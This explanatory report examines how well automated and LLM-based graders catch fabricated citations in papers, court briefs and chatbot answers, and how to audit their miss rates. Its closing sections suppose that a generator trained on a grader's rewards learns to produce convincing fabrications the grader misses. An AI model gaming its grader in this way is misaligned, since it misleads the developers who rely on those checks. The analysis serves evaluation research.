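In published papers, where fabrications are rare, even an accurate program raises mostly false alarms. Xu and colleagues ran CiteVerifier on about 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at AI and computer security conferences, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the flagged references by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, of which 603 were untraceable. Another 1,301 were valid, and 490 pointed to websites, code and other non-academic sources.

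The researchers also checked 400 references that the program had accepted and found no invalid ones, but that sample is too small to rule out that the program missed many. If 0.7% of the accepted references were invalid (roughly 15,000 out of 2.2 million), a sample of 400 would still contain none about 6% of the time.

Language models could not have replaced the research assistants. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 50 valid and 50 invalid references from the audit, with web search on. On average, the models caught 46% of the invalid references and wrongly rejected 70% of the valid ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.38. ERNIE 4.5 caught all the invalid references but rejected 44 of the valid ones. If the valid references came from those the program had flagged, they were unusually hard to find, which would explain part of the result.

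Many tests leave out genuine references. CiteTracer caught 97.1% of 957 faulty references from papers that two conferences had rejected, but a checker that flagged every reference would have caught all of them. *Hallucination Detector* acknowledges the same limitation in its evaluation. Li and colleagues' constructed set does include genuine references, and CiteTracer was right on about 97% of the items in that set. But *CiteAudit*'s results suggest that this accuracy may not carry over to natural references.

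### Court filings

American courts have also received more than 1,000 filings known to contain fabricated citations. A version of ChatGPT produced one reference with the case name "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" but the volume and page number of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A checker that tests only whether the volume and page exist would accept it.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test from 1,000 excerpts of appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. They inserted errors into half of the excerpts and added 300 model-written statements of what a case decided. Checking whether a case exists can catch two of their five types of error (nonexistent cases and mismatched names). Catching the other three (wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misdescribed rulings) requires the text of the decision.

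The table gives results on 390 test items. The GPT-5 agent could search legal databases and the web, and kept a running record of what it had confirmed. The researchers also connected Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, to a legal database.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

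Claude Code, the newer agent, mainly reduces false flags. A law clerk using it would investigate about one false flag for every three real errors, compared with about three for every two with the GPT-5 agent. But Claude Code misses more than a third of the errors, while the GPT-5 agent misses less than a sixth. The two systems had different software and prompts, so the model alone may not explain these differences.

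The GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misdescribed rulings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Official page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, which charge for access. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

Access also affects false alarms. The agents relied on CourtListener, a free database that had no record of 132 correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better because it often looked elsewhere, and it confirmed 40 of the citations that way. A better model can partly make up for a gap in one database, but only if another accessible source has the case. Liu and colleagues point out that Canada has a free public database of judgments from all its courts, with nearly complete coverage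 since 2001.

When the GPT-5 agent overlooked nonexistent cases, mismatched names and altered quotations, access was not always the reason. In 36.7% of these misses, the agent used up its limit of 30 steps before it reached the citation, often after repeating a search that had already failed. Another 30.6% came from lapses such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format. Full briefs would make both problems worse, because the excerpts tested contained a median of two citations, while the longest brief in the collection has over 1,000.

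### Reading the cited source

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about law, research and medicine and told them to cite a source for every factual claim. Its grader judges separately whether the reference is real and whether the source supports the claim. It searches for the source, downloads the full text where possible, including PDFs, and divides it into blocks. A program then selects the blocks closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5-mini reads only those blocks, so the grader can miss a qualification elsewhere in the source.

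Reading the full text sometimes changes the verdict. One claim was that a review article explains how hypothetical particles called leptoquarks could affect a rare particle decay. The earlier checker SAFE, which reads only search snippets, marked the claim as unsupported. The new grader found the discussion in the article and accepted the claim, as the human annotators had.

On research questions, existence checks would have missed most of the failures. The table shows the share of claims that failed each check.

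| Generator | Reference not real or wrong | Claim not supported |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

The grading rules automatically count a claim as unsupported if its reference fails. The difference between the columns is therefore the share of claims that cite a real work that does not support them. For GPT-5.2 with web search, this was about 45% of all claims, and an existence check would have passed all of them. Web search greatly reduced invented references, but for GPT-5.2 it left this share almost unchanged.

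These failure rates are based on a strict standard in which a claim fails if any part of it goes beyond the source, so many failures are exaggerations, not complete inventions. For example, one failed claim was that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference was correct and SimpleQA does contain difficult factual questions, but its designers chose questions whose answers should not change.

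To test the grader, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the labels the students settled on, and how often the students agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Reference is real | Claim is supported |
|---|---:|---:|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' grader | 97.0% | 87.9% |
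| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three graders agreed with people less often on whether a cited work supports the claim than on whether it exists. On support, the new grader agreed with people on only about four more claims than the OpenAI model did. The agreement rates also don't show how often a grader missed a faulty citation.

In a separate check, a person reviewed 100 of the grader's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 86% of those about whether the cited source supported the claim. One disagreement concerned a ruling about the trademark "Fish-Fri". The grader accepted the claim that the ruling sets out a general test for puns and double meanings in trademarks, but the reviewer found only a decision about that name in the opinion.

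### Accepting what the source does not say

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, measured this kind of error directly. For 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, they had a language model write short descriptions like those lawyers put in brackets after a citation. About a quarter of the 3,396 descriptions were accurate, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter added something the decision does not mention. Seven graders received the complete decision with each description, so no error could come from failing to find or access it. The table shows how often each grader wrongly accepted a description as supported.

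| Grader | Contradicted by the decision | Not in the decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Every grader accepted absent details more often than contradicted ones. A grader can reject a contradicted detail by finding one conflicting sentence, but to reject an absent detail it must conclude that nothing in a long document supports the claim. Fabrications usually add details, so the right-hand column is more relevant. Gemini 3 Flash's lead may be partly due to the test's design, because the researchers also used that model to extract the real descriptions on which the invented ones were based.

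The graders sometimes filled gaps with legal information from outside the text. One description said that a case involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gives only the number of the traffic law that the defendant broke. Most graders matched the number to the offence and accepted the description. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error, although a lawyer might reasonably disagree, since the number does refer to that offence. Filling gaps this way is more dangerous when the added detail is merely plausible. A stricter instruction to use only the text might help, but Demir and Canbaz deliberately kept their prompt minimal and did not test one.

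The graders' errors overlapped less than the work on panels might suggest. While 290 descriptions were misjudged by at least three graders, only eight were misjudged by all seven. A rule that accepted a description only if all seven graders found support for it would let through at most eight of roughly 2,550 unsupported descriptions. The average grader rejected 2.2% of the accurate descriptions, so the rule would wrongly reject at most about 15% of them. The rule could be worthwhile for a brief with a few crucial citations, but it requires seven readings of every decision.

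Among absent details, the graders had the most trouble with precedents that a decision never mentions, judging only 72% correctly on average. Llama judged 24% correctly. A simple text search could catch many of these precedents. If a claim says that a court relied on a case, a program can search the decision for the case's name and send the claim to a person if the name does not appear.

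## Measuring how many fabrications a grader misses

Demir and Canbaz could count wrongly accepted descriptions because they knew which ones were false. In ordinary use, nobody knows this in advance. People often discover a false alarm when they open the source and find that the claim was right. A missed fabrication is accepted along with the correct answers, so nobody has a reason to check it again. A low number of flags can therefore mean either that the generator rarely fabricates or that the grader rarely detects fabrications.

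Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case involving an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic quality gate flagged none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Many of the defects they describe are errors in handling orders, not fabrications, but the problem of counting misses is the same.

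The grader had recorded many such defects. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of these notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order. Its scoring form had no category for these problems, so it put 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate did not use the form and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An audit should therefore test the whole system, including what happens after the grader gives its verdict.

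### Designing an audit

An audit compares the grader's verdicts with those of people who have checked the sources:

1. Collect answers from the generator that the grader will check, using the kinds of questions its users ask.
2. Run the grader on all of them.
3. Have people check the flagged answers and a random sample of the accepted ones against primary sources, without seeing the grader's verdicts.
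4. Run the grader on planted fabrications of several levels of difficulty.
5. Report recall and the false alarm rate separately, and keep natural and planted items apart.

Suppose the grader flags 1,100 of 10,000 answers, and people find fabrications in 655 of them. They also check 450 of the 8,900 accepted answers and find fabrications in 22, or 4.9%. This implies about 435 misses among all the accepted answers and 1,090 fabrications in total. Recall is 655 of 1,090 (60%), and the false alarm rate is 445 of 8,910 (5%).

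The prompts determine which fabrications an audit can collect. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ten models produced 69,557 citations when asked for them, but no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request any. A test of invented references therefore needs prompts that request references, and its fabrication rate applies only to such prompts.

An auditor needs to plant fabrications when natural ones are rare. If only 1% of the answers in the example contained a fabrication, the 450 accepted answers would include about two, too few to estimate recall. The planted items could range in difficulty from a reference with placeholder authors, to a chimeric reference, to an accurate summary of a real paper with one invented detail. The auditor should report recall for each level of difficulty, because the average depends on how many easy items were planted.

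Planted fabrications should also resemble those that models produce naturally. The invented citations in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* listed only 1.81 authors on average, fewer than real ones. A classifier that saw only the citation text distinguished invented citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.834 on models left out of its training. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when invented references name identifiable researchers, those researchers have 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real references. A planted reference with five obscure authors would therefore test a grader differently from a natural fabrication. GPT-5.2's false alarm rates differed greatly between *CiteAudit*'s constructed and natural sets, which suggests that even careful imitation may not be enough.

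A single accuracy score can hide a grader's leniency, so recall and false alarms need separate figures. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid or hallucinated feedback.

### How many items to check

The margin of error for a recall estimate depends on the number of fabrications in the test, not the total number of items. The table gives the approximate 95% margin, in percentage points, for a random sample of fabrications.

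| Fabrications tested | Recall of 60% | Recall of 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | ±14 | ±8 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±6 |
| 200 | ±7 | ±4 |
| 400 | ±5 | ±3 |

Fifty fabrications are enough to tell a grader that catches 60% from one that catches 90%. A usable estimate of the miss rate takes about 200, and an auditor who wants a separate estimate for each level of difficulty needs about 200 at each level.

Estimating recall from accepted answers is less precise because few of them contain fabrications. In the worked example, the 22 fabrications found among 450 accepted answers are consistent with a recall between 50% and 69%.

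By a common rule of thumb, if a random sample of n items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. If a random sample of 300 accepted answers contains no fabrications, the error rate could still be 1%, or about 90 fabrications among 9,000 accepted answers.

### When a language model supplies the labels

Checking answers by hand is slow, so many studies have a language model label the test items as correct or fabricated. *CHORD* (2026), a study of a fabrication detector, does this. If the labelling model accepts the same fabrications as the grader, the test counts the grader's misses as correct verdicts.

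Suppose a test contains 100 fabrications and the grader catches 60. The model used to label the test recognises 54 of those 60 but only 16 of the 40 the grader missed. The test then appears to contain 70 fabrications, of which the grader caught 54, so the grader's recall looks like 77% instead of 60%. Gorbett and colleagues' label-free lower bound would not reveal fabrications that both models consistently accept.

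Labels can also make recall look too low. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of "hallucinated". An answer fails reference faithfulness if it contains anything the reference answer does not support. It fails factual correctness only if it contradicts the reference or includes a false specific claim.

A faithfulness test that checks answers only against a reference can overstate how many fabrications a grader misses. For example, a question might ask who wrote *Frankenstein*, with the reference answer "Mary Shelley". An answer that adds that she began it near Geneva in 1816 is true, but it fails the test because the reference doesn't include that fact. A grader that rightly accepts the answer is then counted as missing a fabrication. *CHORD*'s labelling rules could cause this error because they compare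 added facts with a list of acceptable answers.

Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared their labels with those from several automatic methods, including seven language models. Two people who labelled the same 300 answers agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.81). The automatic labels agreed with the human ones substantially less. Many methods labelled too many correct answers as hallucinated. Asking about factual correctness instead of faithfulness reduced this problem for most combinations of labeller and generator.

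Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy results for sentence-length answers depend on GPT-4's grading. They had GPT-4 decide whether each answer meant the same as the expected one, without separately checking whether it was true. They labelled the claims in biographies by hand.

Other studies found closer agreement between automatic and human labels:

| Study | Items checked | Automatic labels compared with human ones | People compared with each other |
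|---|---|---:|---:|
| *Max-pooling Network Revisited* | 1,853 TruthfulQA answers | 95.3% agreement | Not reported |
| *HIVE* | 120 answers | 92.5% agreement | 94.2% agreement |
| *FACTUM* | 100 judgments about citations | Kappa 0.68 | Kappa 0.71 |

These figures need qualification. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) discarded 147 of its 2,000 answers that the labelling model first labelled hallucinated and then, on a second check, factual. If the first label was wrong on all 147, agreement across the full set would be about 88%. The famous misconceptions in TruthfulQA are also easier to recognise than most fabrications. In *HIVE* (2026), agreement fell to 78.3% when the labels had to specify the type of hallucination. *FACTUM* (2026) comes closest to reference checking, but its 100 judgments are too few to show how often the labelling model missed a particular kind of bad citation.

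Human labels contain errors too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, 11 of them part of LLM-AggreFact. They ran four language models on the items, kept those where at least one model disagreed with the human label, and had three graders screen the models' reasoning. People reviewed the remaining 344 items and found that 117 had wrong labels (6.7% of the whole set) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%).

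Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items moved MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, from second to fifth among nine systems. Some of this shift may come from the method, which could only find a wrong label if it differed from the verdict of at least one of four language models, and so tended to move the labels towards language models' verdicts. The label errors probably do not explain why graders in Kumar and colleagues' study did so much better on LLM-AggreFact with the source than without it, because both conditions used the same labels.

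Showing people a model's reasons can expose mistakes, as it did for the specialists in the DeepFact study. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) finds that such reasons can change reviewers' decisions, and warns against treating a single round of labelling as definitive. But persuasive reasons could also lead reviewers to accept the grader's mistakes. Reviewers should record a verdict before they see the grader's reasons, and a third person should settle any disagreement by checking the source.

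Reviewers also miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people independently label the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. They disagreed on eight others, and in seven of those, one person had missed a real defect. Having two people check each accepted answer would catch some of these misses.

### Correcting a reported fabrication rate

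An auditor who knows a grader's recall and false alarm rate can use them to correct the fabrication rate that it reports. The flagged share contains both caught fabrications and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × fabrication rate + false alarm rate × (1 − fabrication rate)

Solving for the fabrication rate gives

fabrication rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

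Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM graders. If a grader flags 11% of answers, with a false alarm rate of 5% and a recall of 60%, the corrected rate is (0.11 − 0.05) ÷ (0.6 − 0.05), or 10.9%. The flagged share is almost right in this example because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

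If the auditor had tested the grader only on easy planted fabrications and measured a recall of 0.9, the corrected rate would be 0.06 ÷ 0.85, or 7.1%. The correction would make the estimate worse, undercounting the fabrications in 10,000 answers by almost 400.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. If the grader has rated 10,000 answers with these error rates, and people have checked 200 fabricated and 200 genuine answers, the margin of error for the 10.9% estimate is about 5 percentage points, ignoring their small-sample adjustments. Checking 1,000 genuine answers instead of 200 reduces the margin to about 3 points. When most answers are genuine, a small error in the estimated false alarm rate affects many of them, so the audit needs more genuine answers than fabricated ones.

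In one of their examples, about 200 human-checked answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but that example is unusually favourable. The grader marks 30% of the answers correct, which is exactly the share it would mark correct if every answer were wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the interval is narrower because the part below zero is cut off. If the same grader marked half the answers correct, the formula would require almost 900 human-checked answers.

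The correction fails when the grader flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less whatever the real fabrication rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei note that their ordering agent's gate would have received a corrected defect rate of zero, even though people had found 23 defects.

The estimate also becomes unstable when recall is only slightly higher than the false alarm rate, because it divides by the difference between them. This difference, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that J can vary greatly with the generator. The table gives J for two graders on answers from two generators.

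| Subject | Grader | Gemma 3 answers | Qwen 2.5 answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders did much worse on answers from Gemma 3. Self-preference could explain this for the Gemma grader but not for Mistral Large, so Gemma's wrong answers may have been harder to recognise. Fiedler found that correcting one generator's results with grader error rates measured on another's answers can reverse a comparison, making the better generator appear worse with high confidence. In simulations with a poor grader and a large difference in J between the generators, this shared correction was less accurate than no correction.

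*Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic factuality measures misjudge different systems by inconsistent amounts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated how often pairs of peer reviewers' comments were similar, correcting for the classifier's error rates. In testing, the classifier found 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, but none of the test pairs had two comments written by people. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates apply to such pairs "plausible but untested".

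Alternatively, the auditor can start with the fabrication rate in a human-checked sample of the generator's answers, then adjust it according to whether the grader flags a larger or smaller share of the full set than of the sample. Fiedler found that one version of this method, PPI++, performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the grader was poor. The method needs human-checked answers from each generator, but an auditor needs those anyway to find out whether the grader's error rates differ between generators.

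### Two audits of scientific references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They looked for each cited title in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and used a language model to remove non-academic items and repair badly extracted titles. Some references in papers from before ChatGPT also remained unmatched, because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers treated this earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the increase after November 2022 as fabricated.

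Subtracting the baseline is the same step as subtracting the false alarm rate in the correction formula. Projecting the trend to the end of 2025 gave an estimate of 146,932 fabricated references for that year.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues did not divide by recall, so their estimate is probably too low. According to their supplement, they counted a title as real if at least three Google Scholar records cited it, so a fabricated title that enough people had copied would pass. Students also searched for 100 unmatched references from each of the four archives, and the share they judged fabricated was consistent with the estimate for every archive. This supports the baseline, but the check did not cover fabrications that the search had wrongly matched.

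Topaz, Roguin and colleagues audited PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, in a 2026 study in *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they checked 97.1 million references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and identified 4,046 as fabricated, about one in 24,000. Their system had a precision of 91%. If that applies to the 4,046, the system wrongly flagged about one genuine reference in 270,000.

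Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in the same archive in more than three years. One likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so their audit could find it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. Their validation measured precision but not recall, so nobody knows how many fabrications the system missed.

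The base rate determines whether a checker is practical for this kind of screening. The table combines the base rates from both audits with the performance of *CiteAudit*'s own checker on natural references, where it had a recall of 95.1% and a false alarm rate of 5.2%. SSRN archives mostly social science papers, and bioRxiv archives biology papers.

| Archive and period | Fabricated references | False alarms per fabrication caught |
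|---|---:|---:|
| SSRN, August 2025 | 1.91% | 3 |
| arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39% | 14 |
| PubMed Central, August 2025 | 0.27% | 20 |
| bioRxiv, August 2025 | 0.21% | 26 |
| PubMed Central, 2023 to early 2026 (Topaz and colleagues) | 0.004% | 1,300 |

At the lowest rate, the checker would flag about five million genuine references to find fewer than 4,000 fabricated ones. Screening at that scale requires a much lower false alarm rate, which usually lowers recall somewhat. A journal editor checking one suspicious manuscript can accept a higher false alarm rate, because the base rate of fabrication is higher and there are few references to look up.

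The librarian Aaron Tay ran into the same problem in a small test. Tay ran a checker on 100 references from two academic search tools that cite papers they have retrieved. It flagged seven as especially suspicious, but all seven referred to real works and had problems such as a missing DOI or a different version of the title.

### Using the grader as a filter

A developer can use a grader to block answers before users see them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a fabrication and the grader has no false alarms. If it misses 10% of the fabrications, 20 remain among the 820 accepted answers, or 2.4%. If it misses 28%, 56 remain among 856, or 6.5%. A false alarm rate of 5% would raise these shares slightly, to 2.6% and 6.9%, and block 40 sound answers.

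Running the same grader again would probably remove few of the remaining fabrications, since it has already accepted them. A check that uses different evidence, such as a database lookup, is more likely to catch them.

Filtering becomes riskier when the system keeps generating answers until one passes. If the generator can't produce the correct fact and never declines to answer, every attempt is a fabrication. With a miss rate of 28% and independent verdicts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 96%. With a miss rate of 10%, it is still 65%. These figures are only a guide because verdicts on similar fabrications are not independent. Even so, a developer should limit the number of attempts and allow the system to return "no reliable answer".

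Human screening also lets many fabrications through. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their fabricated references remained.

### Training a generator on the grader's verdicts

A grader can also supply the reward in training, which makes the generator more likely to write whatever the grader accepts. Seo and colleagues cite three examples from 2023 and 2024 of developers using fact-checking models this way. Training requires so many verdicts that large graders are often too expensive. Small graders are cheaper, but one of them, MiniCheck, did notably worse than the best large model on claims that require several steps of reasoning.

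A missed fabrication earns the same reward as a true answer, so training could teach the generator to produce the fabrications that its grader misses. In the filtering example, the grader misses 28% of 200 fabrications. Suppose 100 of these are crude and the grader catches them all, while the other 100 are convincing and it misses 56. Training then eliminates the crude ones but increases the convincing ones to 150.

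| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fabrications | 200 | 150 |
| Flagged | 144 | 66 |
| Missed | 56 | 84 |

Flags fall by more than half, which overstates the improvement, because fabrications fall by only a quarter and more of them get past the grader. The miss rate doubles to 56% even though the grader is the same. Correcting the new flag count with the old recall would give an estimate of 92 fabrications instead of the actual 150.

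These numbers are hypothetical, and the use of fact-checking models as rewards does not show that any generator has learned to exploit them. But the citation classifier in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* identifies invented references mainly by their short author lists, so a generator rewarded for passing it could learn to add more authors to the papers it invents.

The reward also affects whether fabricating pays. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point, a flagged answer loses c points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the grader misses a share m of a particular kind of fabrication, the expected reward for that kind is

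m − c(1 − m)

Without a penalty for fabrication, guessing scores better than admitting ignorance, as on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The penalty has to exceed about 0.4 points to discourage fabrication at the average miss rate of 28%, and about 1.3 points for convincing fabrications, which graders miss 56% of the time. A developer who sets the penalty from the average miss rate would still reward convincing fabrications.

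To find out whether training has had this effect, people need to check a fresh sample of accepted answers against sources after each round. The developer should keep their verdicts out of the reward so that the generator cannot learn to satisfy the human checkers too.
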